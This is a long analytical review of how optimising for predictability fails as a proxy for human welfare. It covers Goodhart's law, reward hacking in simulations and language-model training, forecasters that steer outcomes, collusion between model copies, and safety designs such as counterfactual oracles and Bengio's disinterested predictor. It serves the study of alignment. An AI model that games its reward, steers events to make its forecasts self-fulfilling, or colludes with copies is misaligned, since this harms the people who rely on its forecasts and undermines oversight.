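Some philosophers think that having a choice matters even to people who would never use it. John Locke described a man who is carried into a room while asleep and locked in with someone he has longed to see. When he wakes, he gladly stays. Locke argued that the man stays willingly but isn't free to leave. A forecaster would predict that he stays whether or not the door is locked.

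Yudkowsky made a similar case for novelty in his 2009 essay "Value is Fragile". He imagined a mind with nearly all human values except boredom. It would find the best experience and replay it everywhere it could reach until the end of time. Every moment would be excellent, but Yudkowsky thought such a future would have lost almost everything worth having. It would also be extremely predictable, because one replay would be enough to predict all the others.

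Someone who thinks only felt happiness matters would say that nothing is missing. On this view, the thousandth replay is worth as much as the first if it feels as good. Boredom helps an animal by driving it out of an empty berry patch before it starves, but a being that is always happy doesn't need it. People recoil from the loop because they imagine being bored in it, though by assumption nobody in it is bored. Likewise, the lock in Locke's example does the man no harm until he wants to leave.

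Defenders of novelty can reply with a different case. If you learned that your last ten years had been one pleasant day, repeated with your memory wiped each night, you would probably feel that you had lost ten years, although no day had felt like a loss. The hedonist can say that the only harm is the distress of finding out. Surveys about what people want can't settle this disagreement, because the hedonist already accepts that people want variety but denies that wanting it makes it valuable.

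Step 5 doesn't depend on who is right. A loop of pain is just as predictable as a loop of joy, so a system optimized only for accuracy would not favor the joyful one, and an empty world contains no happiness. Hedonists can therefore object to most of the worlds that such a system might produce. But those who think that only suffering counts, or that most lives contain more suffering than happiness, might consider an empty world an improvement.

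### The likely shape of the relation

Welfare probably rises and then falls as people become better able to foresee their own lives. This is a judgement based on separate studies of stress and boredom, none of which followed the same people across the whole range of predictability. The best amount of predictability seems to depend on the subject, since people want to know whether their brakes will work but not how a film ends. It also varies between people, as a monk may want a more predictable life than an adventurer does.

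Within ordinary limits, people's welfare probably has no fixed relation to how well an outside system can predict them. While the system is still learning a person's habits, that person loses little except privacy. Their welfare will probably start to fall when the system can improve its predictions only by narrowing what they are able to do.

To check this, researchers would have to measure both kinds of predictability in the same people. They could ask 1,000 volunteers each evening what they expected to do the next day, train a model to forecast the same things from phone data, and compare the accuracy of both sets of forecasts with how well the volunteers said their lives were going. About 800 volunteers are usually enough to detect a correlation of 0.1.

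A workplace experiment could measure the effects of foresight and choice separately. An employer could give a random half of its staff two weeks' notice of their shifts, and let half of each group swap shifts freely. Notice would help workers predict their own lives, and swapping would make it harder for the employer to predict who works when. If the staff with both were the most satisfied, it would suggest that people benefit from foreseeing their own lives and from being free to act in ways others didn't predict.

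It would be unethical to lock up volunteers for years to study extreme predictability. But a prison could let randomly chosen inmates decide what they do during fixed hours in their cells, while keeping everyone's timetable the same. If those inmates' lives improved while their movements stayed just as predictable, the loss of choice would be a likelier source of harm than predictability itself.

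## How predictability fails as a proxy for welfare

A system rewarded for accurate predictions may make the world more predictable, even though few designers would choose predictability as a measure of welfare. Up to a point, people may benefit, since crime, power cuts and sudden illness are both hard to predict and unwelcome. But by Goodhart's law, the link between predictability and welfare tends to weaken when a system optimizes strongly for predictability.

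The British economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in 1975, when writing about monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People have since applied the idea much more widely. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a proxy can diverge from the real goal.

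### Four kinds of failure

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law. A proxy usually equals the real goal plus some error, so whoever picks the highest score tends to pick a large error too. If a family moves to the town that had the fewest unpleasant surprises last year, it will probably get a calm town that also had a lucky year. If luck and lasting calm follow bell curves of equal width, a town that scored 10 points above average is only about 5 points above. The family will be disappointed, but it has still chosen better than average. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether this belongs under Goodhart's law, since nothing unexpected has gone wrong. Regressional Goodhart is also a poor fit for the worry that pursuing predictability leaves people worse off.

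In extremal Goodhart, the link between a proxy and its goal holds over the range that people have observed but breaks down far outside it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) attributes this to optimising so hard that the outcome is no longer typical. The proxy may have been a simplification that works only near the observed range, or the world may work differently past some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, whose relation to height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. People in all existing towns have a fair amount of freedom. Even if a survey found that people live better in the more predictable towns, it would provide no evidence about a town whose residents had no freedom.

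Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers take more words, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. Similarly, a competent government may give a town both regular routines and good lives, while a curfew produces only the routines. Extreme cases include a teacher who alters the grades and a predictor that covers its own camera. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* puts many of its cases in this category.

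Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with different goals. According to a story that may not be true, people in India began to breed cobras after the British authorities offered a reward for dead ones. A police chief whose bonus depended on steady crime figures could leave out crimes that would make the figures less steady. This is a real danger for institutions, but the argument about predictability applies even when nobody cheats and a system pursues only the accuracy its designers asked for.

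The extremal and causal forms therefore fit best, because a powerful predictor would act on the world instead of choosing among existing towns, and it could push predictability far beyond anything in the historical record.

### A town with 150 bits

A toy model shows how both forms can arise from a single objective. A town has 150 bits of entropy a day: 50 from disorder, such as crime and power cuts, and 100 from the residents' free choices. A system tries to reduce the total. It starts with the disorder, because mending cables and street lights is cheap and nobody resists it.

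In the model, each bit of disorder removed adds one point to the residents' welfare. After 50 bits no disorder is left, and any further gain in predictability must come from restricting the residents' choices or reducing their number. The first choices lost, such as where to park, hardly matter, but later ones matter more and more. Losing c bits of choice lowers welfare by c²/50 points.

| Bits removed | Disorder left | Free choice left | Change in welfare |
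|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 25 | 25 | 100 | +25 |
| 50 | 0 | 100 | +50 |
| 75 | 0 | 75 | +37.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | −150 |

Anyone who studied the town during the first 50 bits would find a perfect correlation between predictability and welfare. Welfare then starts to fall, although the objective hasn't changed. After 100 bits the residents are no better off than at the start, and after 150 they are much worse off.

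How long the good phase lasts depends on what is easy to remove. If choices are as easy to remove as disorder, so that both shrink in proportion, welfare peaks after about 19 bits are removed, with a gain of only 3 points, and returns to its starting level after 37.5 bits. But no order of removal avoids the bad ending, because a system that has removed R bits must have taken at least R − 50 of them from the residents' choices.

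### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved general results of this kind. In their model, the world has several attributes, and people always want more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum level. A robot maximises a proxy that increases with some of the attributes but leaves out at least one.

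They first prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could improve its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that counts, so the state would not be final.

The town fits this model if its attributes are predictability, meaning the bits removed so far, and free choice, meaning the bits of choice that remain. Together they can't exceed 150 bits. Residents gain when either one increases and the other stays the same, because the increase comes from less disorder. A system that maximises predictability alone will leave residents with no free choice.

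That isn't always a disaster. If losing every choice lowered the residents' welfare by only 30 points instead of 200, they would finish 20 points better off than they started, though 30 points below the peak.

A further theorem gives two conditions under which the outcome must be bad. The main one is that, for any level of welfare, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this condition, because people care less about further gains in something they already have plenty of. The other condition is that at least one attribute that the proxy omits can fall far enough. If both hold, a robot that fully optimises an incomplete proxy will push welfare below any given level, whatever method it uses.

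In the town, free choice can't fall below zero, so the second condition depends on how bad it would be to live without choices, or for the town to be empty. The theorem also assumes that the robot maximizes its proxy, which few real systems can do.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a recommender system that counts advertising revenue and engagement quality, but not content diversity or community well-being. Total welfare rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens with any other pair of the four attributes. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that this and related papers were not written to find models that are informative about extinction. The theorem derives a bad outcome from certain assumptions without showing that they describe a real AI system.

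### How badly a proxy can fail

Other researchers treat a score as the real goal plus an error, and ask what happens to the goal when someone accepts only very high scores. The answer depends largely on how common extreme errors are. Errors are light-tailed if extreme values almost never occur, as with people's heights, and heavy-tailed if they occur occasionally, as with people's wealth.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when a score's errors are independent of the goal and sufficiently light-tailed, demanding higher scores keeps improving the goal, without limit if the goal itself has none. When the errors are heavy-tailed and the goal is not, the options with the highest scores are on average no better than the rest. For example, a planner might score thousands of policies whose real benefits differ by only a few points, while one score in every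 thousand is 100 points too high. If the planner accepts only policies that score above 50, every accepted policy will have passed because of the error, and on average these policies will be no better than ones picked at random.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They distinguish four outcomes as the required score rises:

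- no Goodhart effect: the score remains informative and the goal approaches its maximum
- benign: the score stops being informative, but the goal still approaches its maximum
- weak: the goal stays below some level that is short of its maximum
- strong: the goal falls to its minimum.

If the goal and the error follow a joint bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, the outcome is benign even if the two are related. The strong outcome appears in an example where the largest errors tend to occur when the goal is low. In one version of this example, the goal averages 1 over all options but about 0.0001 among options that score at least 100 times the smallest possible error.

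*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses a looser definition of the strong form, in which more optimisation makes the goal worse. The town meets that definition after 50 bits because the system can reach the highest scores only by taking away things that people value. Heavy tails are not the cause. Entropy can't be negative, so a predictability score has a ceiling, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score rules out the catastrophe they describe. The error, which is the score minus the change in welfare, is zero at 50 bits, 100 at 100 bits and 300 at 150 bits. A joint bell curve could never produce this pattern, because each extra point of score would be worth the same amount of welfare, so a measure that helped at first would always help.

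Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy as a score that correlates with the real goal under ordinary behaviour. Optimising the proxy counts as reward hacking if it serves the real goal less well than ordinary behaviour does. They tested this in five simulated settings. In one, a few self-driving cars helped regulate traffic, and the researchers rewarded average speed as a proxy for short commutes. The cars learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The penalty for commuting time was about 25 times as large as under ordinary driving. In a simulation of insulin treatment, where the proxy gave priority to saving money, the penalty for poor health was about eight times as large as under ordinary treatment. The real goal also suffered in the other three settings.

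They also prove a limit on the damage, which depends on how far the system departs from ordinary behaviour. Suppose the correlation between the proxy and the real goal is 0.8, and optimisation raises the proxy by two standard deviations. If the departure measures 4 on their scale, the real goal must rise by at least one standard deviation. If it measures 25, the real goal could fall by as much as 1.25 standard deviations. The theorem gives no guarantee for situations that never arise in ordinary behaviour, such as a town without free choices.

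A predictor that influences events is especially likely to leave the range of ordinary behaviour. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) suggests that the strong form of the law may apply to nearly any algorithm that changes the complex environment it is deployed in.

### Forests and surnames

Institutions simplified things to forecast them long before there were computers. The political scientist James Scott gave the best-known account in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber, and therefore revenue, their forests would yield. Mixed woodland was hard to measure, so foresters worked out the yield of a standard tree, cleared the undergrowth and planted rows of trees of the same age and species, often Norway spruce.

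The first generation of trees grew well and was easy to forecast. But villagers lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants, none of which appeared in the officials' accounts. The next generation grew less well, partly because the first had used up the rich soil left by the old woodland. Scott cites an estimate that production fell by 20% to 30%. The damage took about a century to become clear.

The early gain and later loss resemble the town's, but the story is weaker evidence than it first appears. Scott's book is about schemes that failed, so it can't show how often such schemes fail. Heavy cutting and grazing had already damaged many of the woods that the spruce replaced, so it is hard to say how well those woods would have done without the spruce. In 1996 Heinrich Spiecker and colleagues reported that trees in much of Europe were growing faster than before, although extra nitrogen and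 carbon dioxide may have hidden some harm to the soil. The officials wanted more revenue as well as better forecasts, so the effects of predictability are hard to isolate.

Surnames are a more ambiguous case. States promoted them partly to tax and conscript people. Scott and two colleagues note that in many cultures people changed their names as they grew up, became parents and grew old, and that local census rolls often left out people and land. The uncertainty that protected a family from the tax collector could also have kept a doctor from finding them. In the town model, every bit is either disorder or free choice, but real uncertainty may be harmful in one way and useful in another.

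### Rewarding language models for certainty

Recent experiments on language models measure more precisely how a proxy based on low entropy can behave when models are trained to maximise it. Developers often train models on mathematics problems by checking their answers against the correct ones. In 2025 several teams instead rewarded models for being confident or for giving consistent answers, without using the correct answers. Both rewards favour low entropy in the model's own output rather than in the outside world. The experiments measured accuracy on test questions, not welfare, so they show nothing directly about people.

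Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each problem 32 times. Every answer that matched the most common one earned a reward of 1. They trained the model on three sets of problems, and each time its accuracy on new competition problems peaked at roughly double its starting level. On two of the sets, it did about as well as a model trained with the correct answers.

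The third set, DAPO, is large and difficult. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, just as the reward suddenly rose. By step 1,200 the model was answering every problem with a string of essentially random text followed by "1". The reward depended only on the final answer, so training made the answer predictable but not the text before it.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) helps explain both the gain and the loss. It proves that rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a model is given 100 maths problems. On 60 of them, its most likely answer is right, and it gives that answer half the time. On the other 40, its most likely answer is wrong, and it gives the right answer 20% of the time. Its accuracy is 38%. If training makes it always give its most likely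 answer, its accuracy rises to 60%, but it has no chance of solving the other 40. Giving the same answer to every problem would earn just as high a reward, and when a model is constantly given hard new problems, that may be easier than learning to solve them.

The model did not collapse when Shafayat and colleagues trained it for three passes on the easiest third of DAPO, or when they took the majority answers from a fixed copy of the original model. They could also avoid collapse by stopping training near the peak, but they needed a small set of problems with correct answers to find the peak, which they could not have done from the reward alone.

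Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded confidence more directly in *No Free Lunch*. One of their three rewards was minus the average entropy of the model's predictions for the next word or part of a word. In models not yet trained to follow instructions, accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below its starting level. Qwen2.5-Math was an exception and kept improving.

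Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, with only a little from better reasoning. As training continued, the models used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often signal that a model is reconsidering its argument. Removing some of the original entropy therefore helped, as it did with the town's disorder, but the same reward also removed entropy that was useful for solving problems.

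Other teams reported more encouraging results. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced a method whose only reward is the model's certainty about its own words. Zhang and colleagues later tested this reward among others. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Agarwal and colleagues with the first study of entropy minimisation in this kind of training. They found that a model with seven billion parameters, trained without labels, could match models trained on 60,000 labelled examples. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found improvements on five benchmarks, across models of several families and sizes.

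Some of those improvements were large because the models had struggled to follow the instructions and so started near zero. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* reports strong gains for models that were already good at following instructions, while Zhang and colleagues found little or none. The benefit probably depends on the model and the details of training.

Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports that rewarding certainty can make entropy collapse, and proposes using the signal more selectively. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes newer safeguards, including one triggered when correct answers start to disappear from the vote, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

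### Whether predictability is a special case

Predictability is in many ways like other incomplete proxies. Average speed, advertising revenue and agreement among answers can all correlate with the real goal for a while and then diverge from it. But predictability differs from most proxies in two ways that make it a worse one.

Predictability as an objective can count directly against something people value. If a predictor has to forecast what people will do, their freedom to do something else is part of the entropy that lowers its score, and extra resources can't remove that conflict. By contrast, a system that maximises advertising revenue reduces the diversity of content only if diversity gets in the way of revenue, and with enough resources there might be plenty of both. Freedom is in a similar position if the predictor has to forecast only power cuts, because the objective then omits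 freedom, which suffers only if it affects the power supply.

Entropy also doesn't depend on whether outcomes are good or bad. If the power fails on half of all evenings, repairing the power station and demolishing it both remove 1 bit of entropy per evening. The town model assumed that the system would choose repair. If it chose demolition, removing even the first 50 bits could make people worse off.

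A system that optimizes for predictability may make things better or worse depending on how they stand at the start. If the power fails on 10% of evenings, fewer failures mean lower entropy, so a system that makes gradual changes will fix the supply. If the power fails on 60% of evenings, more failures lower the entropy, and the same system will move toward a permanent blackout. Similarly, rewarding a model for agreement among its answers makes it settle on whichever answer was already most common, whether right or wrong. Predictability is therefore a worse proxy for welfare where things usually go badly, which is where people most need change.

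## Whether a prediction objective can be made safe

Because predictability is a poor proxy for welfare, designers could try to build predictors that gain nothing by making the world more predictable. When forecasts affect outcomes, an ordinary accuracy score rewards the forecaster for making the outcome more certain, and usually for exaggerating too. Some proposed fixes remove only the incentive to exaggerate. Readers can then trust the forecast, but the forecaster may still score better by causing a bank run than by preventing one.

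### Changing the scoring rule

No strictly proper scoring rule can remove the incentive for predictability by giving honest forecasters the same expected reward on easy and hard questions. Such a rule makes honesty the best strategy only because an honest forecaster's expected score curves as the probability changes, and equal rewards would flatten that curve. Suppose designers take each log score and subtract the score that the forecaster's own report implied it would get. A forecaster who correctly reports 70% then has an expected reward of zero, as does one who correctly reports 99%, so greater certainty brings no extra reward. But if the true chance is 70% and the forecaster says 60%, its expected reward rises to 0.06 bits, because understating its confidence lowers the score that is subtracted.

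Designers could instead keep the curve but shape it so that exaggeration hardly pays. A forecaster stops exaggerating when the cost of further error equals the gain from further influence. By the earlier formula for how the expected score changes with the forecast, the error at that point is

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (the stake at p) ÷ G″(p)

G″ is also the rate at which the stake grows as the forecast rises, so the error is small if the stake is always small compared with G″. This is the case when the stake grows exponentially at a high rate. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule of this kind to prove their Theorem 5. For a yes-or-no question, designers who know a limit on the forecaster's influence can keep the error below any level they choose.

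Guaranteeing a small error requires penalizing misreports far more heavily at some forecasts than at others. In the bank example, a one-point change in the forecast moves the true chance of a run by at most about 1.25 points. A stake that grows in proportion to e to the power of 125p, where p is the forecast probability, keeps the error under one percentage point. But the penalty for a small misreport is then about 10²⁷ times as large at 75% as at 25%. Nobody could pay a human forecaster on that scale, and a model trained on such a score might be very inaccurate wherever the penalties are small. Theorem 6 shows that every rule with such a guarantee has this imbalance, even between 25% and 75%. The imbalance grows exponentially as designers demand smaller errors.

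With three or more outcomes, no proper rule, however impractical, can guarantee an error below a certain level. Theorem 7 shows that such a level exists for any given limit on the forecaster's influence, and that it is at least proportional to the influence when the influence is small. On a yes-or-no question, the forecast can only go up or down, so the stake has to change steeply along a single line. With three outcomes, it would have to change steeply in every direction at once, which no rule can do everywhere.

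Nearly honest forecasts also do little for the bank's depositors. If the exponential stake is on a run, the AI does best by announcing about a 91.3% chance of a run, and the true chance is then 90.8%. If the stake is on the bank surviving, the AI announces a 9.5% chance of a run, and the true chance is 9.8%. Both forecasts are accurate to within half a percentage point. As with the 1-point bonus, the designers largely decided whether the bank would survive when they chose which outcome to attach the stake to.

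### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a different fix, the counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only for answers that nobody sees. After the oracle answers a question, a random device usually shuts it down with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer. Perhaps one time in a hundred, the device hides the answer instead, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer with a proper scoring rule.

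The oracle's answer affects its reward only when the answer is erased before anyone can read it, so its best answer is what it would expect to happen if nobody read it. If the bank has a 20% chance of a run when the newspaper prints no forecast, the oracle forecasts 20%. If the newspaper prints this, the true chance falls to 15.8% and the forecast is wrong, but the oracle did not choose it for its effect on readers.

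The experiment with 26 fictional companies showed the same pattern. The network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want forecasts that help them prevent the predicted harm, even though preventing it makes the forecasts wrong. A counterfactual oracle would not have lost reward by publishing the 2014 Ebola forecast, because its reward would not have depended on how the epidemic went after people read it.

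This repair removes both incentives, as far as they work through the oracle's answers, but it has practical drawbacks. The hidden answers must be to real questions, so health officials would sometimes have to do without a forecast they needed. The oracle also learns only from hidden answers. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, collecting 1,000 graded answers takes 100,000 questions. Somebody must also be able to grade the hidden answers. For example, a prediction about whether a medical treatment will work can be graded only if doctors test the treatment even when the prediction is hidden.

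The newspaper may also be tempted to consult a second oracle whenever the first one's answer is hidden. If it does, the first oracle has to predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that this can undo the design. If many newspapers used copies of the same oracle, the problem would always be present unless each erasure hid every copy's answer at once.

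*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the world model the oracle uses to choose its answers. People then lose no real answers, but they never observe what happens without one, so they have to rely on the model's prediction of it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers believe are safe. This makes it harder for the oracle to persuade people to release it, but it doesn't remove the incentive to steer events. An oracle that can say only "run" or "no run" still scores best by giving whichever answer is more reliably self-fulfilling. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise against asking it questions where predicting an outcome makes that outcome likely.

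### Forecasts for each possible action

If a forecast affects the world only through what its reader does next, the reader can ask for a separate forecast for each action she might take. The forecasts then can't change the outcome of any one action. But they can still influence which action she chooses, and the forecaster can exploit that.

The hospital choosing between two treatments was one case. That example comes from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, and Hudson works through it with the log score. Action A has a 50% chance of the outcome the decision-maker wants, and action B has a 25% chance. An honest forecaster expects −1 bit. One that claims only 20% for A, so that she takes B, expects

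0.25 × log 0.25 + 0.75 × log 0.75 = −0.81 bits

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule for a single forecaster solves this problem if the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast.

Randomising her choice can solve this problem. Suppose she takes the better-looking action 99% of the time and the other action 1% of the time, and divides each score by the probability of the action she took. The forecaster's expected total is then the sum of its scores for A and B, whichever action looks better. An honest forecast scores −1.81 bits, and the lie about A scores −2.13. But this requires her to take every action occasionally, including disastrous ones. Hudson doubts that people could commit to this, and notes that very small probabilities would require enormous amounts of training data.

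### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's own solution uses at least two forecasters. Each one's final score is its ordinary score minus the average of the others' ordinary scores, so the final scores always add up to zero. Once the decision-maker has chosen an action, a forecaster's own report can't affect the amount subtracted from its score, whereas under the failed flat rule the forecaster could lower that amount by misreporting.

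Suppose two forecasters both know the true chances for A and B. If both are honest, the decision-maker takes A and each scores zero. If one persuades her to take B by lying, but both forecast B correctly, each scores −0.81 minus the other's −0.81, which is also zero. The more predictable outcome helps both forecasters equally, so neither gains by bringing it about.

That removes the reason to lie, and Hudson's "optimistic" rule also penalises lying. Under this rule, the decision-maker judges each action by the most favourable forecast she receives. If one forecaster says that A has a 20% chance and the other says 50%, she goes by the 50% and takes A. The liar expects −1.32 bits from its own forecast and its rival expects −1, so the liar's net score is −0.32. If both lie, she takes B and both score zero. But either of them could gain 0.32 bits by telling the truth about A, so the shared lie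 is unstable.

Hudson proves that when forecasters are equally informed, the decision-maker takes her preferred action in every equilibrium, where no forecaster could gain by changing only its own report. Among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this regardless of her preferences. Developers are therefore unlikely to create the incentive by accident.

The descriptions of the actions must also be detailed. If someone choosing between restaurants asks how much she would enjoy each one without saying what she would order, the forecast could influence her choice of meal. Hudson shows that she can search a long list of detailed options by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, so a thousand options take about ten comparisons.

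### Experiments with zero-sum training

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker chose actions partly based on the forecasts. Unlike ordinary training, the procedure accounted for how each forecast would change the decision, so it directly rewarded steering.

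Models trained on the ordinary log score became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both measures of accuracy improved and her results kept getting better. One version of zero-sum training set each model against an identical copy. Another used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model. Both did about equally well.

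In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Training with dropout reduced the steering faster and further than removing the reward for it. This is encouraging because developers may not notice steering until a model has learned it. But the networks were small and could influence outcomes only through one simulated decision-maker.

### Unequal knowledge and collusion

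Zero-sum scoring works less well when one forecaster knows more than the other. Suppose the decision-maker averages their forecasts. Hudson shows that this is also safe for two equally informed forecasters if her preferences meet a standard consistency condition. But now suppose one forecaster knows the true chances, 50% for A and 25% for B, while the other knows nothing and says 50% for both. If the informed forecaster is honest, the averages are 50% for A and 37.5% for B, so she takes A and the informed forecaster scores zero. If it says 20% for A instead, A's average falls to 35% and she takes B. The informed forecaster's expected score is then −0.81 bits before subtracting its rival's −1, so misreporting A raises its expected zero-sum score from zero to 0.19 bits.

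Using two copies of the same model makes their knowledge more equal, but it may make collusion easier. The two scores add up to zero, so the forecasters can't both raise their scores by colluding. But if they share some other aim, they can give the same false forecast without lowering either score. Even without a shared aim, a model might reason that its copy will do whatever it does. It would then expect a score of zero whether it lies or not, so the chance of the other copy forecasting honestly would no longer deter it from lying.

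The method also assumes that forecasters influence the world only through their forecasts. A forecaster that could act in other ways would gain by making events easier for itself to predict than for its rival. For example, after its rival had forecast that a candidate would win an election, it could bribe that candidate to withdraw.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Holding outcomes fixed during gradient training removes the direct reward for steering them, but selection and other kinds of training can bring that reward back. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would predict the world without pursuing goals in it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a system can be made safe by holding outcomes fixed throughout training.

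The predictor starts from a broad set of initial beliefs and learns to give the probabilities that a fixed set of data supports. The data distinguish what someone said from what is true, so a claim that the Earth is flat counts as a fact about the person who made it. This is meant to stop the predictor from picking up people's aims by imitating what they write.

The central requirement is that nothing in training may reward, penalise or select a predictor for the consequences of publishing its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on live forecasts and choosing between versions by their live records. Choosing by live records is how the publisher with forecasters in 100 towns ended up predicting disaster in all of them. Developers may later add new events to the data and train again. This should not cause the slow drift that Kosoy described, because her predictor drifted by ignoring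 the effects of its own forecasts, and this one is supposed to treat its published forecasts as causes.

Separate software decides what to publish. In the bank example, it would query the predictor for the probability of a run if the newspaper printed 10%, 20% and so on, and find that forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if printed. It would then choose among those three by written rules that people can inspect, such as taking the forecast with the least expected harm. A guardrail also withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

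### The safety bound and its assumptions

Training is partly random, so it could still produce a dangerous predictor, one that causes too much harm even behind the guardrail. To limit the probability of this, Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how far they are from the training target. They then prove that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in any group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

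The proof is a few lines of algebra, and the safety of the system depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical replies for each of 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

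The theorem doesn't assume independence, but the example is much less reassuring if the errors aren't independent. A single habit, such as underrating the harm in any orderly outcome, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a thousand had that habit, the probability of all 10,000 errors occurring together would be one in a thousand. Training is supposed to include questions about harm, which would count against such a habit, but nobody knows by how much.

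No one can yet measure C or R directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones that are about equally far from the target. Finding many would show that R isn't small, but R might not be small even if the search found none.

The argument also depends on the ideal predictor, the one training aims at, being safe behind the guardrail. This isn't guaranteed, because many answers that each add an acceptable risk could together add an unacceptable one. The argument leaves out misuse, honest mistakes, and predictors that interact with each other. The designers also have to define harm, and Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

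They answer several objections. One is that a capable network might develop hidden aims by accident. They reply that acting on those aims would require a coordinated pattern of errors, which should be rare and which training does not encourage. Another is that a model may contain information that its answers leave out. Their predictor has to state the assumptions behind some of its answers in ordinary language so that people can check them, but they accept that this solves only part of the problem.

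### Whether the formal test catches a taste for predictability

Bengio and colleagues also define their central requirement mathematically. Roughly, if two sets of possible futures were equally likely beforehand, swapping them should make no difference to training, so a training score that favoured one set over the other would fail the requirement.

A preference for predictable futures might pass the test, because that preference depends only on how certain the future is, not on which future happens. In one of the paper's own examples, a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast sets the odds of each direction, within limits of 25% and 75%. The test rules out a predictor that drives the marker to a chosen spot on the right, but allows one that always pulls it back to the centre, because that behaviour stays the same when left and right are swapped.

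Pulling the marker back to the centre also makes it easier to predict. After 100 fair steps, the marker's position has about 4.4 bits of entropy. If each step has only a 25% chance of moving away from the centre, the entropy is about 1.4 bits. Each forecast along the way gives exactly the right probabilities.

The main protection against a predictability-seeker is the plain-language requirement that developers never reward or select a predictor for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues say the relation between this requirement and the mathematical version still needs study.

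### Adding what people value

Designers could also keep the reward for accuracy and add something to outweigh it. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows how hard it is to reward an adviser for both accuracy and good advice. The adviser recommends an action and forecasts its result. Suppose the best action leads to one of four equally likely outcomes, while another leads to a bad outcome for certain. Under a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, an honest forecast earns 0.25 for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so the adviser recommends the bad action.

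They prove that a rule which always rewards the best recommendation can give the adviser a reason to be accurate only about the result's expected value to the client. Every such rule is equivalent to giving or selling the adviser shares in the client's project. The client must therefore be able to judge afterwards how well things went. Hudson objects that this is often difficult, and that the outcome may change what people value or whether they can report it honestly.

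Adding a reward for free choice has a similar problem. In the toy town, the system earned one point for each bit of entropy it removed. If it also earned two points for each bit of free choice that remained, it would no longer gain by restricting choices. But the reward requires a measure of free choice, and if that measure counts all the entropy in what people do, it counts burglary as free choice. The system could also make up for deciding where residents live by letting each of them pick one of 16 wallpapers every day, which adds 4 bits per person.

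A novelty bonus has a different flaw, since curious agents in earlier experiments still caught the butterflies. If designers write human preferences into a system's expectations, they need the same description of a good world. If they reward welfare directly but omit part of it, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to the omitted part.

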